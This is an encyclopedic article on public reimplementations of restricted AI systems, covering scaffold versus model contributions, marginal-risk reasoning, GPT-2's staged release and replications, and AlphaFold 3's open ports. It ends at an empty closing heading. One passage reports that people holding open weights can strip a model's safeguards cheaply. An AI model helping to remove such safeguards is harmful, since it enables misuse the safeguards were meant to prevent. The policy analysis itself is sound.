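# Open reimplementations of restricted AI systems and the risks of publishing them

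## What a port copies and what it leaves out

AI developers often publish a paper or an announcement with a system's results but withhold the code, the trained model or permission to use it. These are restricted systems. Outsiders frequently try to rebuild them, and a rebuilt version that is released to the public is called a port. Since 2019, people have made ports of language models, a program that predicts protein structures, research assistants, a coding tool and a system that finds security flaws in software.

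Some ports perform almost as well as the original on the tasks its owner reported, while others share little with it beyond a name. Most of the difference comes from which parts of the original the rebuilders could learn about, obtain or replace.

### The layers of an AI system

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program that turns an input such as text into an output. The model's architecture is the design of the calculation. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. Someone who has only the architecture would still need to train the model or obtain trained weights to get useful outputs.

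An agent is a model that carries out tasks of many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, the scaffold, to send it instructions, run the commands it proposes, return the results and decide when to retry or stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness, where "harness" means the scaffold. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly defines the harness as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and resumes its work. However, machine-learning researchers have long used "harness" for a suite of tests, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out, and Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) because practitioners kept confusing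 the terms.

| Layer | What it is | What outsiders usually learn about a restricted system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make the model work | Nothing, unless the owner offers them for download (an open-weight model) |
| Architecture | The design of the model | An outline in research papers, often less for commercial models |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Very little |
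| Scaffold | The program around the model | A description or diagram, less often the code |
| Prompts | The written instructions the scaffold sends | Some examples |
| Evaluators | Programs or models that check and score the output | The measure of success, not always the program that applies it |
| Computing budget | The hardware and time for training and running | Seldom enough to work out the cost |

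*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose and found that training data and training compute were among the subjects they shared least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index also changed its criteria and added companies in between. Model cards, the short documents developers commonly publish on how they trained and tested a model, leave a further gap for agents. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) observes that these cards don't describe how anyone queried the model during a test.

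One layer of a product can also be open while another is closed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found 23 fully closed. The developers of the other seven, which include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had published the scaffold. But nearly all 30 agents depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose owners have not released the weights.

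*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much harder copying becomes when a layer is missing, though it covers academic research, where authors are far more open than companies. The team classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A third came with code, data and weights; 44% lacked the weights and 13% lacked the code. The team then gave AI agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with everything released, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. Each group contained different papers, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the missing layer, and the agents did not run on the strongest models of the time. In an earlier replication effort that *RECLAIM* cites, people did better, reproducing 162 of 255 papers without the original code. Computing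 needs were especially hard to recover, and the team could take an estimate straight from the text for only 20 of the 100 papers.

Someone can have every layer of a system and still be unable to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish what an owner makes available from what people can practically run. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but they estimate that running it at reduced precision takes at least eight specialised processors, or about $200,000 of hardware at early-2025 prices.

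### Four things people call a port

The most common kind of port is a scaffold rebuilt from a description. *OpenEvolve* (2025) is an open version of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves computer programs by repeated variation and selection. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs, has language models propose changes, scores the results and feeds the best ones into the next round, without training any model on the problem. This makes the method easy to copy, since someone rebuilding it needs a clear description of the loop, a way to score answers and paid access to an existing model. On one geometry problem from the AlphaEvolve paper, OpenEvolve came within 0.04% of Google's figure.

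Guessing a model's architecture is a much weaker form of copying than porting a system. *OpenMythos* (Gomez, 2026) provides code for a design that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is "suspected" to use, with a disclaimer that the design is based on public research and speculation. The download is about 42 kilobytes, far too small to contain the weights of a working language model.

Other people try to reproduce published results with other models and care less about copying the machinery. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested its own agent on problems for which Google had reported AlphaEvolve's scores. It had to use those reported scores for the comparison with AlphaEvolve, but it could run OpenEvolve directly with matched settings and budgets. Success in such a test proves that the original system is not the only way to reach the result, but it is poor evidence about how the original works. Copiers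 also know in advance that a good answer exists, an advantage the first discoverers lacked.

Finally, some ports rewrite leaked code. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked publicly, and claw-code is a rewrite that followed. The leaked source had more than 512,000 lines, according to a repository on GitHub. A leak like this exposes all of the scaffold but none of the model's weights. Rewriting leaked code also differs from a clean-room reimplementation, in which people who have never seen the source write new code from a description of what the program does.

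### Telling which layer carries the capability

The value of a rebuilt scaffold depends on how much the scaffold contributed to the original system's success. Suppose a laboratory's agent solves 70 of 100 test tasks, using a strong model that only the laboratory can run and a scaffold that the laboratory has described. Outsiders rebuild the scaffold faithfully, put a weaker public model inside it and solve 20. Comparing the two scores doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed, because the models differ. Running each model without the scaffold as well would help show how much the scaffold adds.

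| Tasks solved out of 100 (invented numbers) | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Weak model | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Gain from the stronger model | 30 | 50 | |

Adding the scaffold gains 10 tasks with the weaker model and 30 with the stronger one, an average of 20. Swapping in the stronger model gains 30 tasks without the scaffold and 50 with it, an average of 40. In this example the model contributes more than the scaffold, and each adds more when combined with the other. The outsiders could truthfully say that their scaffold doubled the success rate, but their port would still solve fewer than a third of the tasks that the original solves.

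The conclusion would reverse if the weak model with the scaffold had solved 60 tasks. The scaffold's average gain would then be 40 tasks and the model's 20, so the laboratory's description of its system would have given others most of the system's performance.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this two-by-two grid the minimum valid design, provided that the tasks, computing environment, grading and stopping rules stay the same. Outsiders often cannot complete the grid for a restricted system. If only the owner may run the strong model, the top row contains a single number, reported by the owner.

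Experiments with models that researchers can run give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software-repair tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. But they had picked models of nearly equal strength, which nearly guarantees a small difference between models, and they limit their thesis to such models.

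*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds and five models on general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. The largest effect of changing the scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. The size of this effect is uncertain because the figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault (it is 14 if they count as failures) and because the simplest scaffold had a somewhat different set of tools. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but Opus, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks, much as in the invented table. The pattern did not extend to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

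The best evidence on the other side comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), which ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Two models' scores varied by less than 2 points across scaffolds, and the third's varied by 7.5. The first two had little room to improve because they solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so the finding may not hold for tasks that models still mostly fail. The scaffold did affect running costs, since one model, Kimi K3, used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

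When models differ greatly in capability, the choice of model usually affects performance more than the scaffold does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that one scaffold's score on a software benchmark rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was replaced with the later Claude Opus 4. Scaffolds mattered nearly as much for the older model, whose scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), however, the small GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold outscored the larger GPT-5.4 without one on all four benchmarks, with the best results where fixed steps could replace open-ended reasoning. Because the relative effects of scaffold and model vary, finding out what a particular port has copied requires measuring it on the task in question.

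### Why owners restrict their systems

Owners of powerful systems usually cite fear of misuse publicly as their reason for restricting access. This concern is strongest for weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed the dangers of open-weight models, and its *Public Safety* explains that people with direct access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards. One experiment it cites did this to a Llama 2 model for less than $200. An owner also cannot take weights back once other people have them. An owner who instead keeps the model on its own machines and lets people send it requests can watch for abuse, limit how much each customer uses and, as Solaiman and colleagues note, block a user at any time.

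The commercial motive for withholding weights is just as clear, since rivals could use released weights to sell a service without paying for the training. Scaffolds have market value too, and Zhang and colleagues remark that vendors have strong competitive incentives to make theirs different.

Sometimes the owner lacks the right to publish. A developer that trained on material licensed from others, or on material whose use is in dispute, has reason to keep its training data private even if it favours openness in general. Wan and colleagues mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle one copyright case. Licences also restrict systems after release, for instance by permitting academic use and forbidding commercial use. An owner who offers a large model to the public also has to pay for the machines that run it, and may limit the number of users because it has few machines.

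Owners often have several of these reasons at once, and a single measure can serve them all. By selling access through its own servers, a company can look for misuse, earn money, keep the weights from competitors and ration its hardware. An outsider can rarely tell from the restriction alone which motive weighed most, and the stated reason may not be the only one. The motive matters when judging a port, because a port that gets around a restriction meant to prevent attacks could harm the public, while one that only reduces the owner's sales may not.

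### Dual use and marginal risk

Many restricted systems are dual use, meaning that the same ability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Software security is the standard example. A program that finds flaws helps maintainers repair them, but it also helps attackers build exploits, which are working programs or inputs that turn a flaw into an attack. NTIA likewise notes that if AI models acquire advanced offensive abilities, defenders can use those abilities to secure their own systems.

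That a port could help an attacker is therefore not much of an argument against publishing it, since the same holds for a great deal of ordinary software. The more useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The risk a port adds depends on the baseline, meaning what an attacker can already use. NTIA's baseline for open-weight models included search engines, closed models with their safeguards circumvented, and free attack software such as Metasploit. NTIA judged the added risk of cyberattack uncertain, based on evidence up to 2024. For a port, the baseline also includes the owner's own paper and any earlier ports, so a second copy of the same system will usually add less risk than the first did.

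The effect of publishing a scaffold also depends on which model the user already has. If the tasks in the invented table were attacks on software, publishing the scaffold would give someone with only the weak model 10 more successes in 100, and someone with access to the strong model 30 more.

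## GPT-2 and its independent replications in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in prose that felt close to human, although it often took a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

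OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called withholding the full model an experiment and wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

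In May OpenAI turned this delay into a plan, called staged release, to publish a family of models one at a time, from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the episode, explains that the time between releases was for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, selected partners in AI and security could study the larger versions.

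| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the released model | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | The misuse risk was well below the full model's, and many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Research with partners on misuse and benefits had followed the May release |
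| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The weights would help people detect generated text, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

Many researchers thought the precaution was unnecessary. One day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some considered GPT-2 nothing special and suspected that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage.

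*OpenAI*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, urged the company to publish GPT-2 and compared the model with photo editing. A century ago most people trusted photographs, and Photoshop would have looked like the ultimate propaganda tool. People have since learned to doubt pictures, and the essay predicted that they would learn to doubt text too. It also objected that OpenAI's case for the danger rested on a few selected stories. OpenAI had acknowledged choosing its samples by hand but believed they were fairly representative.

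*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, questioned the Photoshop comparison and the common belief that access to AI is good in itself. The reply argued that as AI grows more powerful, it matters more that people use it for beneficial ends.

OpenAI defended withholding GPT-2 largely by pointing to the models that would come after it. It expected that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, noted that biotechnology and computer security had long debated the same problem, and offered GPT-2 as a case study. On this view, even someone who thought GPT-2 harmless could support withholding it, because a habit of caution is easier to establish before a dangerous model exists. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any model, since a more dangerous one might follow.

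Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that the severity of future risks is hard to predict, and that this is a big problem for anyone using imagined risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). Clark still wanted governments to monitor AI's progress and its effects on society.

### Connor Leahy's unpublished model

The norm OpenAI hoped for was tested publicly on 6 June 2019, when Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter replication of GPT-2. He said he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) estimates that the work took 200 hours and that he spent €600 to €800. Google supplied the computing power, which was the expensive part, through a programme that gives researchers access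 to its AI chips. Leahy trained the model for about a week on a cluster more powerful than the one he believed OpenAI had used.

OpenAI had not published its training code, so Leahy had to guess at much of the training procedure, including how the company had adjusted the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) during training. He collected his own web pages. He also used a different training algorithm, because the usual one needed more memory than his chips had.

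A week later Leahy decided not to publish the model. By then it had also turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), written after OpenAI had helped him test it, gives scores on three standard collections of text. The scores are perplexities, which measure how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th of N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

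A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a story passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had the right hardware and the published paper, but his model matched GPT-2 in size and had little of its ability. He doubted that it was as dangerous a text generator as even the smallest GPT-2. His first evaluation had misled him because he had let test data mix with the training data and had used metrics he did not fully understand.

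He gave two reasons for still keeping the weights private. Someone might save computing time by starting from his model to build a better one, and he believed the faults in his training setup were easy to fix. He also thought that releasing even a weak model would undermine his message about caution.

Conversations with OpenAI had helped change that message. In a 2021 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 033*), Leahy recalled that he had first thought the company's policy silly. OpenAI staff then argued to him that GPT-2 was probably safe but some later model would not be, so it was worth working out early how to disclose such models responsibly. He still disagreed with them about GPT-2 but came to see their concern as reasonable.

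The weights became a held-back component, a part that a port's author builds but chooses not to publish. Leahy had already published his code, instructions for collecting the data and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than any GPT-2 that OpenAI had released by then. Withholding the weights therefore did little except leave others to pay for training themselves. Leahy also gave up little, because his model performed badly, so the episode is weak evidence that the arguments that persuaded him would persuade someone whose copy worked.

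### OpenGPT-2

By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Some developers had copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided against releasing the large GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model they used to study how to detect machine-written news.

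This restraint ended before the end of the month, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They and their colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided through the same programme that had supplied Leahy.

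The students started from Grover's code, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept most of the settings. Grover's developers had held back their largest models, but with their training code the students avoided much of the guesswork that Leahy had faced.

The students, Gokaslan and Cohen, had to rebuild GPT-2's dataset from OpenAI's brief description. OpenAI had collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. Gokaslan and Cohen gathered links with more than three upvotes, extracted the English text and removed near-duplicates. They excluded Wikipedia because several tests draw on it, and dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and could not reach GPT-2's developers for details. They still reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most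 test sets.

According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the OpenWebText dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

The students argued that if two newcomers could easily replicate GPT-2, so could many others, and keeping their model private would not stop anyone determined to misuse the technology. They also argued that publishing it would help defenders, because large language models were the best available tool for recognising text from other such models.

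The first point is stronger for well-resourced groups than for casual abusers. A state propaganda agency could find $50,000 and some engineers, but a spammer might not bother until the weights were free to download. The point about defence is harder to settle. In May OpenAI had released about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of four model sizes and two generation methods, so defenders could train a detector without the largest model. However, OpenAI found that detection depended heavily on the generation method, and that retraining a model on new material made its output harder to recognise. Defenders who wanted to prepare for those variations needed the weights.

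Whatever danger OpenGPT-2 did add, the baseline was already high, because OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model had just become public.

### What OpenAI found by November

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November together with its findings. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of generated text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model improved on the 774-million-parameter model by much less than that model had improved on the smaller one, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release. OpenAI was judging marginal risk, but only by how believable readers found the text. The ratings don't measure how much effort a propagandist would save by getting usable text more often.

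Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 models on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the models produced propaganda for each ideology. The experiment showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but it did not show that any had done so.

OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why a few percentage points matter so much, suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 95 of the generated articles and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about 10. OpenAI concluded that its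 detector was not good enough to use alone, and published it while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or confirmed cases of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Staged release as a method

The lack of visible misuse has at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very useful to criminals and propagandists, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The nine-month staged release could not show which was right, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. It was better suited to comparing each model size with the next, as in the Cornell ratings, but results from a small model are a poor guide to a larger one with new abilities.

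A staged release also needs other developers to wait. Shevlane treats this dependence on coordination as central to the method in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis with a chapter on GPT-2. When any of several groups can publish alone, the least cautious one decides for all of them, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. OpenGPT-2 shortened the period without a public model of the full size from almost nine months to a little over six. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

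Such a delay can give defenders access to a capability before it becomes widely available, but cheaper computing shortens this head start. Willison (2024) noted in *28th May 2024* that anyone could by then train a model like the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, kept the idea of staged release but recommended that outside auditors examine models during the process. Auditors who depend on a developer for early access might soften their findings to keep it, so the report proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access.

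Leaks are another weakness. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This time the company kept the weights and sold access to the model through its servers. Leahy, who had withheld his GPT-2 replication, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In March 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that he no longer trusted OpenAI, which he thought had become too commercial, and that researchers could not study the safety of large models without direct access to them.

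In *Episode 3*, a later interview from the Open Source Initiative, Leahy argued that almost all the damage from GPT-3 was done once OpenAI's paper showed such a model was possible, since a government could then build its own. He thought EleutherAI's smaller models would add little to that danger and would help researchers who could not afford to train one. But he said the group would not release a model far larger than any before it, because nobody would know what it could do.

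## AlphaFold 3 and the open models built from its paper

Google DeepMind and its drug-development sister company, Isomorphic Labs, described AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how biological molecules fit together, in the journal Nature on 8 May 2024 but withheld the code and weights. DeepMind's reasons were mainly commercial, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Many of the scientists without access to AlphaFold 3 wanted it for their daily work. By January 2025 three groups had published reimplementations based on the paper, and by 2026 three open models were more accurate than the original.

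### What AlphaFold 3 predicts and how

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, the previous version, predicted these shapes well enough to earn its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. Its output is a position in space for every atom. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe a method that works in roughly five steps:

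1. The user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain, and a text code for the structure of any other molecule. The program divides this input into tokens, one for each amino acid or DNA or RNA unit and one for each atom of other molecules.
2. The program looks up similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across species, they probably lie close together in the folded protein.
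3. The program builds a pair representation, which is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. A complex of 500 tokens has 250,000 entries, each made of 128 numbers that come to describe how the two tokens relate in space. A network of 48 blocks revises the table again and again so that the entries agree with each other. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
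4. A diffusion module turns the table into atom positions. It starts with the atoms in random places and removes the randomness a little at a time, using the table as its guide.
5. The program repeats the process from different random starts, usually producing 25 candidates. It estimates how accurate each one is and returns the candidate it ranks highest.

To train the diffusion module, DeepMind took known structures, shifted their atoms at random and had the module predict where the atoms belonged:

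noisy positions = true positions + σ × random noise

The module has to learn local chemistry, such as the angles between bonds, when σ is small, and the overall arrangement when σ is large. Diffusion models tend to generate tidy structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version to the training data, because that version predicted such parts as long, loose loops.

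One of the main tests used PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached. The score for each prediction is the root-mean-square deviation,

r.m.s.d. = √((1/N) × Σ dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of the small molecule's i-th atom, after lining up the part of the protein around it. A prediction succeeds if the result is below 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). AlphaFold 3 did much better than Vina, a standard program for this task, even though Vina had information from the solved structure that researchers would not normally have.

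AlphaFold 3 gave molecules the wrong handedness in 4.4% of its predictions on the PoseBusters benchmark. It also predicts static structures for molecules that move. Some enzymes are open when nothing is attached to them and closed when something is, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

### A Nature paper without code

The Nature paper came with pseudocode, which outlines a program but can't be run. Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which was limited to non-commercial work and, at first, to ten predictions a day. According to GEN's trade-press article *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, the website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. Scientists therefore couldn't try it on new drug candidates, while Isomorphic was using the model to design drugs with pharmaceutical companies.

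Ten scientists protested in an open letter to Nature's editors, and the letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that the limits prevented researchers from checking the paper's claims or using the model at scale, and that turning the pseudocode into working code would waste months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought a paper disclosing so little belonged on a company website. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. GEN reports that he told the editors it would be a mistake to publish without code, and that they did not let him review the revised version.

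Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code after considering factors such as biosecurity, and then works with the authors on substitutes such as pseudocode. A later editorial argued that journals should engage with companies because private money pays for most of the world's research, and much of that research never reaches a peer-reviewed journal.

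That is a reasonable argument for publishing company research, but it doesn't justify holding companies to a lower standard than universities. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who later led one of the open reimplementations, called this a double standard. An essay in Undark suggested that DeepMind could have posted the paper on bioRxiv, a site for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, until it released everything needed to reproduce the results. That would have made the method public just as quickly.

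After more than 500 people signed the letter, members of the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) carries a notice of the release, dated 11 November. The code was free to download for non-commercial use, but researchers had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the weights, as Goddard (2024) told colleagues in the mailing-list post *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*.

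Nature's *Addendum* to the AlphaFold 3 paper describes the released program as inference code, which runs a trained model. Outsiders still had to write their own training code. Two years later, the weights were still available only from DeepMind, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how AlphaFold 3 behaves on different hardware. The study's code is licensed for almost any use, but its AlphaFold 3 predictions are covered by Google's non-commercial terms.

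### Commercial and biosecurity reasons

DeepMind was open about its commercial motive. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, told Nature that the company wanted to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The bans on commercial use and on new drug-like molecules fit this motive because they protect a drug business, but they are poorly suited to preventing biological attacks.

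Skipper's reply to the critics mentioned biosecurity, but DeepMind's own review gives that reason little support. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), published on the same day as the Nature paper, explains that company staff and outside experts assessed the model's risks and benefits, and that an internal safety council then reviewed the assessment. Over the development of the whole AlphaFold series, DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security. The company concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release because it did not materially increase risk compared with structure-prediction tools already available.

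DeepMind was judging its own product, which it was about to release as a website. The website blocked a small number of viral proteins, which DeepMind described as a trial of safeguards for more powerful future models. This filter would not apply to downloaded weights, so the review did not fully establish whether publishing them would be safe. But if DeepMind had considered publishing the weights a serious danger, promising them to academics within weeks would have been strange.

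### Building AlphaFold 3 again

| Port | Builders | First public | Licence and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | By October 2024 | Open source |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two companies | November 2024 | MIT licence, which permits commercial use; about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time |
| Protenix | ByteDance, a Chinese technology company | January 2025 | Open source |
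| OpenFold3 | A consortium led by AlQuraishi at Columbia University | October 2025 (first preview) | Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use; 256 Nvidia H100 processors for the second preview |

The builders of the open models had an advantage over the students who copied GPT-2, because AlphaFold 3's most important training data were already public. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive, holds about 200,000 structures determined by experiment. Boltz-1's developers trained it on structures from the archive, using the same cut-off date as DeepMind, 30 September 2021.

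The extra training data, which consisted of predictions from other models, took more work to recreate. For the second preview of OpenFold3, the consortium collected about 13 million protein sequences, predicted two structures for each with its earlier reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and kept the one with the higher confidence score. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* also lists several mistakes in the first preview, including one that gave the model wrong information about which parts of a known structure belonged to the same chain. The consortium has published its training code and datasets as well as its weights, so OpenFold3 is more open than AlphaFold 3 in this respect.

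Some details of AlphaFold 3 were never written down. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, says these include technical settings for parts of the calculation. He adds that OpenFold3 still differs from AlphaFold 3 in some ways.

Other differences were deliberate. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) started from the published description but reordered some of its operations and redesigned the part that estimates confidence. They trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 8.7 million examples, compared with about 38 million for AlphaFold 3. They credit some of the reduction to their changes, but they could test the changes only on smaller models, so they can't say how much each one helped the final version.

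### How accurate the ports are

Wohlwend and colleagues reported that Boltz-1 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, by other researchers, compared AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on complexes involving antibodies and T-cell receptors, which the immune system uses to recognise its targets. AlphaFold 3 generally did clearly better than the other two.

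FoldBench, a benchmark of 1,522 molecular structures, gave a similar result. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on only 47.9% of the benchmark's antibody complexes, though it still did much better than the other models compared, including the early ports.

The second preview of OpenFold3 came much closer to AlphaFold 3 on the rest of FoldBench. It matched or beat AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and on proteins with RNA, and was slightly behind on single DNA and RNA molecules, pairs of proteins, and proteins with DNA. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The OpenFold3 Team still concluded that no reimplementation had yet matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule.

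The remaining gap seems to come partly from choosing among candidates. On Runs N' Poses, a test that groups proteins and small molecules by their similarity to the training data, the OpenFold3 Team scored both the candidate each model ranked highest and the one closest to the known structure. OpenFold3 was further behind AlphaFold 3 on the first measure than on the second, so it often produced a good structure but failed to pick it.

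AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions keep improving as it makes more attempts, even at 1,000 random starts, which makes good candidate predictions especially valuable for antibodies. The OpenFold3 Team found that its own model and the first full version of Protenix also improved with more attempts, but less than AlphaFold 3 did.

The open letter had warned that restricted access might make it impossible to check whether a port worked as well as the original. DeepMind largely solved that problem for academics by releasing the weights. The OpenFold3 Team, for example, obtained its AlphaFold 3 results on antibodies through an academic collaborator.

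### Open and closed successors

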